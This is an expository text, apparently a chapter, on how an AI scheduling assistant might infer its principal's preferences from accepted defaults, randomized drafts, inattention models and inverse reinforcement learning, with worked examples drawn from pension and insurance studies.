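Suppose the assistant now fills in a time for each new meeting, and the principal can keep it or change it. The filled-in time is a preset option, which the principal gets by doing nothing. If the assistant always fills in 9 a.m. and the principal keeps it nine times out of ten, the principal might like mornings or might rarely open the invitations, and the calendar would look the same either way. Economists have studied this problem mostly in pensions and insurance, where employers and governments choose the preset and sometimes change it.

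### Why acceptance is weak evidence

People may keep a preset because changing it is a nuisance. In the first section's travel example, leaving the filled-in morning slot therefore showed only that *d* ≥ −5, so the person may still mildly prefer afternoons.

People may also not notice that they had a choice. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, studied low-income employees in Germany after the public pension system began enrolling them automatically. Participation rose by 23 percentage points, even though most people opted out. The effect was stronger among people who didn't know whether they were enrolled, and it is hard to infer from their participation that they wanted a pension.

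People may also keep a preset because they take it as advice. A principal who thinks the assistant has checked everyone's calendar has a good reason to keep the preset time of 9 a.m., but that reason no longer holds if the assistant picked the hour arbitrarily.

Accepting a preset is strong evidence that it suits the principal only if they accept unsuitable presets much less often than suitable ones. If the principal keeps 95 percent of the drafts that suit them and 90 percent of those that don't, keeping a draft multiplies the odds that it suits them by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Changing a draft is more informative because it halves those odds.

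In practice, people can accept a preset option at about the same rate whether or not it suits them. In *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) studied low-income older Americans whose preset drug insurance plan was determined by chance. How good the plan was hardly affected whether people stayed passive, even when keeping it would substantially reduce the drugs they took. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that 96 percent of people followed the preset when it changed from one year to the next. Netspar's *The effects of nudging on pension savings decisions* reports a similar result from the Netherlands, where people for whom a preset may be unsuitable choose it just as often as others.

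### Comparing two presets

Because accepting a single preset shows little about what people prefer, Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, compare choices under two different presets. They call the preset a frame, a feature of the situation that can affect which option people choose but not which one they prefer. In their hypothetical example, a company wants to use its customers' data for advertising, and 40 percent of customers allow it when they have to opt in, compared with 65 percent when they have to opt out. Each customer sees only one version, so the company can't tell who would have answered differently under the other.

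Let Y1 be the share of people who choose option 1 when it is the preset, and Y0 the share who choose it when the other option is. Suppose that a share *a* of people would choose option 1 under either preset, a share *b* would choose the other option under either preset, and everyone else takes whatever is preset. When option 1 is not the preset, only the first group chooses it. When it is, everyone does except the second group. So

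Y0 = *a* and Y1 = 1 − *b*.

The people in the first two groups are consistent choosers, because the preset doesn't affect their choice. Their share of the population is

*a* + *b* = Y0 + 1 − Y1,

and the share of them who prefer option 1 is

*a*/(*a* + *b*) = Y0/(Y0 + 1 − Y1).

In the data example, 75 percent of customers are consistent, and 0.40/0.75, or about 53 percent, of those are willing to share their data. The other 25 percent follow the preset, so their choices don't show what they prefer. If none of them prefers option 1, the proportion of all customers who do is Y0, or 40 percent. If all of them do, it is Y1, or 65 percent. The company knows only that between 40 and 65 percent of its customers are willing, so it can't tell whether a majority is.

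### What the formulas assume

Inferring a preference from these choices requires that the preset not change which option a person prefers, an assumption that Goldin and Reck call frame separability. The assumption allows the preset to make the other option more troublesome to choose. But if the preset is informative advice, someone who accepts it under two different presets may be choosing well both times, in which case there is no single preference to recover.

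The group that faces one preset must be similar to the group that faces the other (frame exogeneity). Assigning presets at random ensures this on average. If the groups differ, the gap between Y1 and Y0 partly reflects that difference, so it no longer measures how many people follow the preset.

The consistency principle assumes that anyone who would choose the same option under both presets prefers it. This is weaker than the usual revealed-preference assumption, which applies to every choice. The principle fails when some other bias affects both choices. For example, an employee who turns down a pension under either preset because of impatience they later regret would count as preferring not to have one.

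Finally, the preset must not push anyone away from itself (frame monotonicity). Suppose a share *c* of people are contrarians who always reject the preset. They choose option 1 only when it isn't preset, so Y0 = *a* + *c* and Y1 = 1 − *b* − *c*. The formula for the share of consistent choosers who prefer option 1 then gives

(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

which is closer to one half than the true value, *a*/(*a* + *b*). A result above one half is therefore still a valid lower limit for the consistent choosers.

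The bounds for the whole population become much wider. They run from Y0 + Y1 − 1, or zero if that is negative, to Y0 + Y1, or one if the sum exceeds one. Suppose 30 percent choose option 1 when it isn't preset and 40 percent when it is. Then 30 percent could be contrarians and 40 percent could follow the preset, with all of them preferring option 1. In that case, 70 percent of people prefer option 1, even though only a minority picks it under either preset.

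### Pension enrollment at one company

Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American health care and insurance company that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had studied. Until April 1998, new employees joined the company's 401(k) retirement savings plan only if they signed up. After that, the company enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. Under both rules, it added 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 percent of pay.

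Enrollment was 49.1 percent when employees had to sign up and 85.9 percent when they had to opt out. If no one is a contrarian, who always chooses against the default, then 63.2 percent of employees (0.491 + 1 − 0.859) are consistent choosers, who make the same choice under either default. Of these, 77.7 percent (0.491/0.632) prefer to enroll. Among all employees, the share who prefer to enroll is between 49.1 and 85.9 percent. If there may be contrarians, the lower limit falls to 35.0 percent and there is no upper limit below 100 percent.

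The assumptions are fairly plausible here, though not equally so. If employees had taken the new preset as advice, those hired earlier would probably have moved toward the preset contribution rate too, but Carroll and co-authors found that they didn't. Enrollment was higher under the new rule in every demographic group, as one would expect if there were no contrarians, although a few could be hidden in each group.

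The comparison is between 4,185 people hired in the year before the change and 5,702 hired in the year after, so employees were not randomly assigned to the two rules. Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) shows that the later group was somewhat younger and lower paid, with 37 percent under 30 compared with 31 percent of the earlier group. Young and low-paid employees were the least inclined to enroll, so this difference probably makes the 77.7 percent slightly too low.

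The consistency principle is harder to defend. Goldin and Reck estimate that a majority prefers not to enroll in all four groups of employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000. Impatience could explain that, but employees could keep the company's contributions only if they stayed for two years, so those who expected to leave soon had a good reason not to enroll. Goldin and Reck find that the groups with the strongest preference for enrollment were also the most likely to still be at the company after two years. The R² is above 90 percent, which supports the view that employees had good reasons for their choices.

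### People who follow the preset may want something different

The 77.7 percent figure applies only to employees whose choice didn't depend on the preset. Extending it to everyone would require the other employees to have similar preferences, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

People are more likely to overrule a preset when more is at stake for them, so those who overrule it may have different preferences from everyone else. Suppose changing the preset is as much trouble as losing $50. Of 100 employees, 70 would gain $20 by enrolling and 30 would gain $200 by not enrolling. Nobody signs up when sign-up is required, so the share enrolled is Y0 = 0. When enrollment is automatic, 30 people opt out, so the share enrolled is Y1 = 0.70. The formula correctly gives 30 percent as the share of employees who choose the same option under either preset, and zero as the share of that group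 who want to enroll, but 70 percent of all employees want to enroll.

Another reason is that attention may be correlated with traits such as education or income that also affect preferences. With other characteristics held constant, employees who earned more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those who earned less than $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrollment.

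Goldin and Reck try several ways of correcting for this. The table shows what each set of assumptions implies about the share who prefer to enroll.

| Assumptions | Employees who follow the preset | All employees |
|---|---|---|
| The four assumptions above | 0 to 100% | 49.1 to 85.9% |
| Also: people who follow the preset are no keener on enrolling than consistent choosers | 0 to 77.7% | 49.1 to 77.7% |
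| Also: within groups of similar pay, age, sex and race, both kinds of employee have the same preferences | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Instead: within such groups, only the stakes determine who follows the preset | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The last two rows rest on opposite explanations of why similar employees differ in consistency. Consistency is unrelated to what employees want in the third row and depends entirely on how strongly they want it in the fourth. Both rows show a clear majority for enrollment, so that conclusion doesn't depend much on which explanation is right. The estimate for people who follow the preset is much less secure because it differs by 15 points between the two rows.

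A researcher can also learn about some of these people by making the choice easier. In a continuation of the data example, a simpler form raises Y0 from 0.40 to 0.45 and lowers Y1 from 0.65 to 0.50. The share of consistent choosers rises from 75 to 95 percent. Of the 20 percent of customers who have become consistent, a quarter (5 percent of all customers) are willing to share their data, compared with 53 percent of those who were consistent already. With primes marking the shares under the simpler form, the formula is

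(Y0′ − Y0)/((Y0′ + 1 − Y1′) − (Y0 + 1 − Y1)).

Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument. It must not affect what people prefer or make anyone less consistent. It provides no direct evidence about the 5 percent who still follow the preset, and if it affects only a few people, the estimate will be very imprecise.

Different people also follow different presets. de Bresser and Knoef (2025), in *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, ran a randomized survey experiment in which Dutch respondents could keep their pension contributions as they were, suspend them or double them for one, three or five years. Presetting either a three-year suspension or a three-year doubling raised the share of people who chose that option by 22 percentage points. But the suspension preset mostly affected people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling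 preset affected patient people, people who don't procrastinate and especially impulsive people. Who counts as a consistent chooser therefore depends on which presets the researcher compares, and a correction that works for one pair may not work for another.

In other settings, a correction may hardly be necessary. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues attribute two thirds of the variation in active choice to temporary changes in each person's attention. If people notice a decision mostly by chance, those who choose actively are close to a random sample, and their preferences are a good guide to everyone's. The pension data don't seem to fit this pattern, since consistency rose steeply with pay.

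### Separating inattention from preference

Goldin and Reck's method doesn't require knowing why people follow presets, but for some purposes the reason matters a great deal. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) consider four possible causes: the time and effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention, and anchoring, in which the preset influences even the contribution rates that people actively choose. They find that the best preset rate, and how much it matters, depend on the cause. Procrastination is compatible with the consistency principle if people choose well when they eventually do choose. Anchoring is a bigger problem because even people who change the preset may not choose the rate they would have chosen without it.

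Manzini and Mariotti (2012) model inattention directly in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*. In their model, a person notices each option *x* with a fixed probability γ(*x*), independently of the other options, and chooses the best one they notice. If they notice none, they get a fallback, such as leaving the shop without buying anything. The probability of choosing *x* is therefore γ(*x*) times the probability of noticing no better option.

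Suppose a principal prefers 3 p.m. to 9 a.m. but notices a free 3 p.m. slot only 30 percent of the time and a free 9 a.m. slot 80 percent of the time. When both are free, the principal books 3 p.m. 30 percent of the time and 9 a.m. 56 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8). An observer who judged by frequency would wrongly conclude that the principal prefers 9 a.m. Removing each option in turn reveals the actual preference. Without 3 p.m., the share of 9 a.m. bookings rises to 80 percent, but without 9 a.m., the share of 3 p.m. bookings stays at 30 percent, because the principal only ever books 9 a.m. after missing the 3 p.m. slot.

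The observer can also calculate the attention probabilities from how often the principal ends up with the fallback. If *F*(*xy*) is its frequency when only *x* and *y* are on offer, then

γ(*x*) = 1 − √(*F*(*xy*) *F*(*xz*)/*F*(*yz*)).

If the principal notices a free 11 a.m. slot half the time, the fallback frequencies are 0.14 for 9 and 3, 0.10 for 9 and 11, and 0.35 for 3 and 11. The formula then gives 1 − √(0.14 × 0.10/0.35), or 0.8, which is the correct probability that the principal notices the 9 a.m. slot. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices from all possible menus uniquely determine both the ranking and the attention probabilities. But if attention to an option could vary freely with the rest of the menu, the model would fit any choices.

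The model also requires that the observer can recognize the fallback. When an assistant presets 9 a.m., a 9 a.m. meeting could mean that the principal chose that time or noticed none of the options. Because removing an option affects only the options ranked below it, the model generally violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the previous section's setting, an observer could mistake a principal's inconsistent attention for a second set of preferences.

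Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use changes in price instead of changes in the menu. In the simplest version of their model, a person is either asleep and keeps the preset, or awake and compares all the options. The probability μ of being awake depends on the price of the preset, since a large increase may prompt people to look at the alternatives.

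If everyone were awake, raising the preset's price by $10 would increase a rival's share by as much as raising the rival's price by $10 would increase the preset's share. Economists call this symmetry. If some people are asleep, the preset's price has an extra effect, because it also wakes people up. Write *s*₀ and *p*₀ for the share and price of the preset, and *s* and *p* for those of a rival. The rival's share is μ times its share among people who are awake. Differentiating, and canceling the terms that symmetry makes equal, leaves

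∂*s*/∂*p*₀ − ∂*s*₀/∂*p* = *s* × ∂log μ/∂*p*₀.

Suppose a rival has 6 percent of the market. A $10 increase in the preset's price raises the rival's share by 1 percentage point, while a $10 increase in the rival's price raises the preset's share by 0.4 points. The difference of 0.6 points is a tenth of the rival's share, so the increase in the preset's price raised the number of people who compare the options by about 10 percent. Calculating the actual number requires a further assumption, for example that everyone compares the options once the preset is expensive enough.

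Abaluck and Adams-Prassl apply a richer version, in which people who are awake may still overlook some options, to 79,286 people in Medicare Part D, the US drug insurance program for older people. Of these, 93.7 percent kept the previous year's plan. A standard model in which everyone considers every plan can explain this only if getting used to a new plan is as bad as losing $1,224, about three times the average annual premium. The model that allows for inattention explains the same inertia with a much weaker dislike of adjusting to a new plan, equivalent to losing $287, and estimates that only about 15 percent of people consider any plan other than their own.

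They also have different implications for policy. If everyone were paying attention, moving people to cheaper plans would achieve nothing, because they would switch back. If people are inattentive, moving everyone brings almost no benefit on average, because many would save less than it costs them to adjust, but moving only those who would save at least $300 brings large benefits.

The method works only if a worse preset prompts people to make an active choice. If people are passive for reasons unrelated to the plans, the symmetry can hold even though hardly anyone is choosing. The low-income patients in the study by Brot-Goldberg and colleagues seem close to this case, since the quality of the preset barely affected their passivity. A researcher would probably learn little about such people from price changes, and would do better to vary the preset itself.

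### Randomizing the assistant's drafts

An assistant can easily vary its presets to apply Goldin and Reck's method to one principal's meetings, though they studied groups of people who each chose once and don't test this extension. Suppose the assistant finds meetings for which 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. are both free and equally convenient for everyone else, and tosses a coin to decide which hour to put in each draft. The coin tosses produce choices under both presets, which the formulas require. Y1 is the share of meetings that end up at 9 a.m. when 9 a.m. is the preset, and Y0 is the share that end up at 9 a.m. when 3 p.m. is the preset. Here, the consistent choosers are meetings for which the principal would pick the same hour whatever the draft said.

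| At 9 a.m. after a 9 a.m. draft (Y1) | At 9 a.m. after a 3 p.m. draft (Y0) | Consistent | Of these, 9 a.m. preferred | 9 a.m. preferred in all meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 95% | 89% | 85 to 90% |
| 90% | 20% | 30% | 67% | 20 to 90% |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0 to 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 to 100% |

An assistant that always drafted 9 a.m. would have data only from the first column. It couldn't distinguish a principal who nearly always wants mornings from one who changes the draft only when they want an afternoon.

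In the last row the principal accepts every draft, and the formula becomes 0/0, as it did for Suleymanov's compliance when the assistant and the principal chose alike. The principal may be inattentive, indifferent or unwilling to make the effort of changing a draft. If effort is the only reason for not changing drafts, and changing one is as much trouble as five minutes' travel, the two kinds of acceptance together imply −5 ≤ *d* ≤ 5. If the principal never looks at the drafts, accepting them implies nothing about *d*.

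The method requires a manageable number of meetings. With 100 drafts of each kind and the shares in the second row, the standard-error formula in Goldin and Reck's appendix gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 51 to 82 percent for the share of consistent meetings in which the principal prefers 9 a.m. This interval assumes the meetings are independent, and it does not cover the 70 percent of meetings in which the principal would follow the draft.

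The coin toss guarantees only frame exogeneity. A principal who believes the assistant had a reason for drafting 3 p.m. may take the draft as advice, so the assistant should explain that it picks the hour at random when it sees no reason to prefer one hour over the other. An irritated principal may change drafts just to assert control, which would violate frame monotonicity. A principal who makes the same mistake under both drafts will appear to prefer the result.

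Earlier drafts may also affect later responses. In *Good Nudge Lullaby*, De Haan and Linde found in experiments that people who had faced good presets were more likely to follow later ones than people who had faced random presets, and did worse as a result. The better an assistant's drafts usually are, the less it may learn when the principal accepts the next one. Data from the assistant's first weeks may therefore not describe how the principal responds a year later.

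The assistant can also randomize how easy a draft is to change, for example by sometimes showing the other hour as a button next to it. This would be a decision quality instrument, and the assistant would learn what the principal wants in some meetings where they would otherwise have followed the draft.

The appendix extends the method to options with a natural order, such as a choice among more than two meeting hours. The assistant would compare a draft proposing an early hour with one proposing a late hour, and repeat the calculation at each cutoff, such as before or after noon. The principal doesn't have to choose the same hour under both drafts. For example, a principal who moves a 9 a.m. draft to 10 a.m. and a 3 p.m. draft to 11 a.m. shows a preference for a meeting before noon, as long as their favorite hour lies between the two results.

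## Recovering rewards from sequences of actions

So far, each meeting has been a separate choice, and booking one at 9 a.m. didn't affect which slots were free for the next. But many choices change what a person can do afterwards. Someone who goes to the office in the morning can't work from home an hour later without traveling back. People may take an action for its own sake or for what it leads to, and an observer who sees only the actions has to infer how much each reason contributed.

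### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such choices is the Markov decision process. At each step, a person in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of the next states, called the dynamics, depend only on s and a. A reward t steps from now has a weight of γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy specifies the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards.

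In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees the states and actions and tries to find r. Econometricians call the same problem dynamic discrete choice. In both fields the observer usually assumes that γ is known and that the person understands the dynamics, which the next section questions.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for machine learning in 2000 and pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that any other constant reward does the same. If the person always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others also fits.

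Ng and Russell's solution was to pick the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That makes sense for an expert pilot, who presumably has strong reasons for each maneuver. But it gives the wrong answer for a principal who follows a default out of indifference, because it selects the reward that makes following the default matter most.

### The soft Bellman equation

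Observers can learn more from behavior that varies, provided they assume something about why it varies. The usual assumption extends the noise model from the first section to many steps. If we set the scale of the noise to 1 and write E[·] for the average over next states, given the current state and action, the model is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

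Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing as usual afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. The first two lines form the soft Bellman equation. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The logarithm here is a smooth version of that maximum, and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

The two fields justify these equations differently. In econometrics, each action also has a random payoff that the person sees and the observer doesn't, such as the benefit of staying home today to receive a parcel. In machine learning, the person receives a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of their choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give every possible record the same probability if the random payoffs follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. Rawat and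 Rust see no clear reason why people would value unpredictability in itself, but no amount of this kind of data could show that they don't.

### What behavior leaves open

Taking the logarithm of the third equation and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

A long enough record shows the policy π and the dynamics in every state that the person keeps visiting, but it doesn't show the value V of each state. Cao and colleagues prove that for any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and gives the states those values.

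It follows that two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy if and only if, for some function c of the state,

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = c(s) − γE[c(s′)].

If two rewards produce the same policy, we can write out the formula for each r and subtract. The policy terms cancel, leaving the equation above with c = V₁ − V₂. Conversely, suppose we add c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to a reward. If V solved the soft Bellman equation before, V + c solves it now, because the subtracted γE[c(s′)] offsets the higher value of the next state. Every Q(s, a) rises by c(s), the same amount for every action in that state, so the choice probabilities don't change. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the new reward can't lead to any other behavior.

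This change to the reward is called potential shaping, and c is the potential. Ng and co-authors described it in 1999 as a way for a designer to change a reward without changing which policies are best. According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved the identification result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each state. One degree of freedom hardly matters, because it only adds the same constant to every reward.

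### Two rewards for the same behavior

Suppose a principal is either at home or at the office, and each day can stay or move to the other place. The discount factor is 0.9. The table shows two possible rewards.

| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Move from home to the office | 0 | −9 |
| Stay at the office | 0 | 1 |
| Move from the office to home | 0 | 10 |

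The second reward is the first reward plus potential shaping, with a potential of 0 at home and 10 at the office, though it seems to describe someone who hates going to the office and loves leaving it. The shaping works like a refundable deposit. It subtracts 9 for going to the office, which is what a refund of 10 tomorrow is worth today, and adds 10 for leaving. It also adds 1 for each day at the office, just enough to make up for the delay in getting the refund.

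Under the second reward, every plan that starts at home is therefore worth 0, and every plan that starts at the office is worth 10. For example, leaving the office at once and then staying at home earns 10, and staying at the office forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is also 10. Both rewards leave the principal indifferent between staying and moving in either place, so both predict that the principal stays half the time and moves half the time.

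If the assistant's default is also to stay or move with equal probability, the principal matches it exactly. The same ambiguity arises with any other default. Suppose the principal pays for departing from a reference policy π₀, as in the section on reference policies, with β again as the price of departure. The formula for the reward becomes

r(s, a) = β log(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

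When the principal matches the reference policy in every state, the first term is zero and the reward is V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where V can be any function. An exact match in a single choice implied a flat reward, provided the reference policy was the principal's real baseline. But a flat reward is only one of infinitely many possibilities in a sequence of choices, even with the right baseline. The match still implies that all plans from the same starting state are equally good.

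A known end date can remove some of the ambiguity. If nothing after Friday counts, nobody will refund the deposit. On Friday, a principal with the second reward would almost certainly stay if at home and leave if at the office, while one with the first reward would do either with equal probability. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behavior through a known end date determines the reward up to a constant. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know what the final state is worth. If the observer doesn't know that value, the principal might still care about being at the office on Saturday, and the ambiguity returns.

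### Comparing plans without knowing the reward

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that every reward that fits the behavior gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics, the discount factor and the starting point stay the same. Potential shaping adds the same amount, the potential of the starting state, to the value of every policy, so the difference doesn't change.

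The observer can therefore use any reward that fits. The simplest is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the observed policy, which makes V zero everywhere.

Suppose the principal now stays on 80 percent of the days that begin at home and 50 percent of those that begin at the office. The log-policy reward is log 0.8, or −0.22, for staying at home, −1.61 for going to the office, and −0.69 for either action at the office. Starting from home, we can compare two plans:

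- Staying at home forever is worth −0.22/(1 − 0.9), or about −2.2.
- Going to the office and staying there is worth −1.61 + 0.9 × (−0.69)/(1 − 0.9), or about −7.8.

The first plan is better by 5.6. Adding the deposit from the last example lowers the reward for going to the office by 9 and raises the reward for each day there by 1. The daily increases are worth 10 on arrival, and therefore 9 on the day the principal sets out, so they cancel the reduction and the first plan is still better by 5.6.

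*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concludes that comparing policies in an unchanged environment doesn't require recovering the exact reward. It is enough to learn to predict the person's actions and to learn the environment's dynamics.

The comparison doesn't extend to different starting points. Whether the principal would rather begin the week at home or at the office depends on the potential, which could make either one better by any amount. An assistant that books the principal's Sunday night flight may be making this choice, and the record of the principal's weekday actions would not help it choose.

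The values above also leave out the random payoffs, and including them can reverse a comparison. Counting only the rewards, staying at home forever beats the principal's actual behavior by 3.2. But the principal may have gone to the office for good reasons that the observer couldn't see, which a fixed plan would ignore. If so, the actual behavior is better by 2.2 once we include the random payoffs. An assistant should therefore find out why its principal made the trips before trying to spare them the commute.

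### Predictions under changed conditions

An observer often wants to predict what a person would do if something changed. Economists call this prediction a counterfactual. It is identified if every reward that fits the record gives the same prediction.

According to van der Laan and colleagues, removing an option is one such change. Suppose the office starts closing every night, so a principal who is there has to go home the next day. If we solve the soft Bellman equation with the log-policy reward and without the option of staying at the office, we find that the principal would stay at home on 87 percent of the days that begin there, up from 80. Adding any potential to the reward gives the same answer. The options at home haven't changed, so an observer who treated each choice at home as a separate decision would miss this effect.

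Van der Laan and colleagues also show that the observer can predict how the principal would behave with more or less noise. The observer can predict the effect of a known bonus too. If the principal receives an extra 1 for each day spent at the office, we add 1 to the reward for those days in every candidate, and the candidates still differ only by potential shaping. But the bonus has to be stated in units of reward. The scale of the noise is unknown, so the record doesn't show how many of those units a dollar is worth.

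Changes in the dynamics are different. Write E for averages under the old dynamics and E* for averages under the new ones. The term that had no effect before can be split into two parts:

c(s) − γE[c(s′)] = (c(s) − γE*[c(s′)]) + γ(E*[c(s′)] − E[c(s′)]).

The first part is potential shaping for the new dynamics, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The second is generally a real change in the reward wherever an action now leads to a different state. Rewards that imply the same behavior in the old environment can therefore imply different behavior in the new one, and a later section shows how to use this difference to tell them apart. Changing the discount factor causes the same problem.

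In 2021, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues examined which counterfactuals economists can trust when the reward is only partly known. Rawat and Rust quote their conclusion that predictions can be sensitive to the assumptions used to identify the reward, but that there are "important classes of counterfactuals that are robust" to them. Before relying on a prediction, an assistant could add a few different potentials to its estimated reward and see whether the prediction changes.

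### Normalizations

Researchers who need a single reward usually add an assumption, called a normalization, that picks one of the rewards that fit. The most common normalization fixes the reward of one action in each state, often at zero. For that action, V is then the only unknown in the formula r = log π + V − γE[V(s′)]. This gives one equation per state, which is enough to solve for V, and the formula then gives all the other rewards.

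Suppose we fix the reward for staying at zero in the 80 and 50 percent example. At home, the equation is 0 = log 0.8 + V − 0.9V, so V is 2.2. The same calculation gives a V of 6.9 at the office. The reward for going to the office is then −1.61 + 2.2 − 0.9 × 6.9, or about −5.6.

The next table compares this normalization with two others that also reproduce the principal's behavior exactly. The last two columns show what each predicts during a train strike, when a principal who tries to move ends up back where they started.

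| Normalization | Home: stay, move | Office: stay, move | Tries to leave home | Tries to leave the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is worth 0 | 0, −5.6 | 0, 4.2 | 0.4% | 99% |
| Moving is worth 0 | 1.0, 0 | 0.4, 0 | 28% | 39% |
| The two actions average 0 | 0.6, −0.6 | 0.1, −0.1 | 23% | 45% |

During the strike, both actions lead to the same place, so only the immediate rewards matter. The first normalization attributes the whole appeal of leaving the office to the trip itself, so it predicts that the principal will go to the station almost every day even though the train isn't running. Setting the reward for doing nothing to zero implies here that a day at home is exactly as pleasant as a day at the office, so it isn't the neutral choice it may appear to be.

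Kang describes fixing one action's reward as "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Each description is right for some uses of the model. As the first section explained, the model fits the record perfectly even if the assumed reward is wrong. The choice of normalization doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the old environment or the prediction about closing the office at night, but it could greatly affect predictions about a strike.

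A normalization is more credible if it rests on a fact about the situation. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and co-authors on readers of serialized fiction, who decide after each episode whether to pay for the next one. Readers can also quit, and the researchers set the reward for quitting and everything after it to zero. This choice is plausible because a reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, but it assumes that quitting after a cliffhanger is no more annoying than quitting after a dull chapter.

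Outside data can also supply the missing numbers. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward in each state under some reference policy is enough, instead of the reward of one particular action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests getting this average in medicine from records of how patients fared under standard care. An assistant could do something similar by asking its principal at the end of some days how the day went. The answers would need to be on the same scale as the rewards, and the principal would need to rate the day itself, not what it led to.

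### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another approach is to restrict the form of the reward. Suppose the principal cares only about where they are, not about which action they take there. In the home and office example, staying and moving lead to different places, so adding a potential that differs between the two places would make the reward depend on the action. The potential must therefore be constant, and behavior determines the reward up to a constant.

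Unlike fixing one action's reward, this assumption can be tested. A principal who stays at the office half the time must regard being at home and being at the office as equally good for the future. The principal should then also stay at home half the time, but actually does so 80 percent of the time. No reward that depends only on the place fits this behavior, so either the trip itself matters or some other part of the model is wrong.

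Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and co-authors introduced in 2018, uses this restriction. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's. The classifier's score is built from a reward and a potential, in the hope that the potential will absorb whatever is specific to the training environment. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A policy from an earlier method that only imitated the demonstrations failed completely, but the robot learned to crawl with the reward from the new method.

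This success depends on conditions that often fail outside a simulator. Kang shows that the guarantee requires deterministic dynamics, a reward that depends only on the state, enough overlap between the next states that different states lead to, and training that reaches its exact optimum. If the learned reward can also depend on the action, potentials can again move between its two parts without affecting the fit. Kang points out that the classifier then recovers only log π, which the observer could have estimated directly from the demonstrations.

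### States the principal never visits

All these results apply only to states that the record covers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a policy is optimal from a given start if and only if it matches the soft-optimal policy in the states that can occur. Its behavior in other states doesn't affect its value. A record from that start therefore can't show what the person would do in those other states, and any reward there is compatible with the record. Fixing one action's reward doesn't help, because the formula also depends on the probability of that action, which the observer has never seen.

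Suppose the principal could also go from home to a gym, but never did in 300 days at home. The true rate of gym visits is then probably below 1 percent. If the principal stays at home 80 percent of the time, the model implies that going to the gym is worth less than staying by at least log(0.80/0.01), or about 4.4. This limits only the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of being at the gym. The principal may dislike the trip or the gym itself, and the record contains no evidence of what they would do once there.

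The model also assumes that the principal considered going to the gym each morning. If they didn't know it existed, or never thought of it, the 4.4 does not measure their tastes.

Gaps of this kind are likely when the assistant plans the principal's days. If its default never includes the gym and the principal follows the plan, the record will contain no gym visits, however much the principal might enjoy them. The default then determines both which actions the assistant sees and which states it can learn about. A log-policy reward estimated from such a record would assign minus infinity to going to the gym, and an assistant that planned with that reward would never schedule a visit.

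## When beliefs, patience and mistakes are also unknown

The calculations about home and office assumed that the principal chooses noisily but sensibly, knows where each action leads, and gives each day 90 percent of the weight of the day before. None of these assumptions came from the record of stays and trips. If an observer doesn't know how the principal gets from preferences to actions, many more preferences fit the same behavior, including the exact opposite of the principal's true preferences.

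Suppose the principal picks 9 a.m. over 3 p.m. 80 percent of the time when both are free, so the log-odds are log 4, or about 1.4. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes such choices with a formula that amounts to

log-odds = η + k × (value of 9 a.m. − value of 3 p.m.),

where k ≥ 0 measures how much attention the person pays to the values, and η is the pull of a habit or default. Like the principal's unknown baseline in the section on reference policies, η can make any values fit the 80 percent.

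| Explanation | Value of 9 a.m. minus 3 p.m. | k | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes mornings, no habit | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent, with a habit | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
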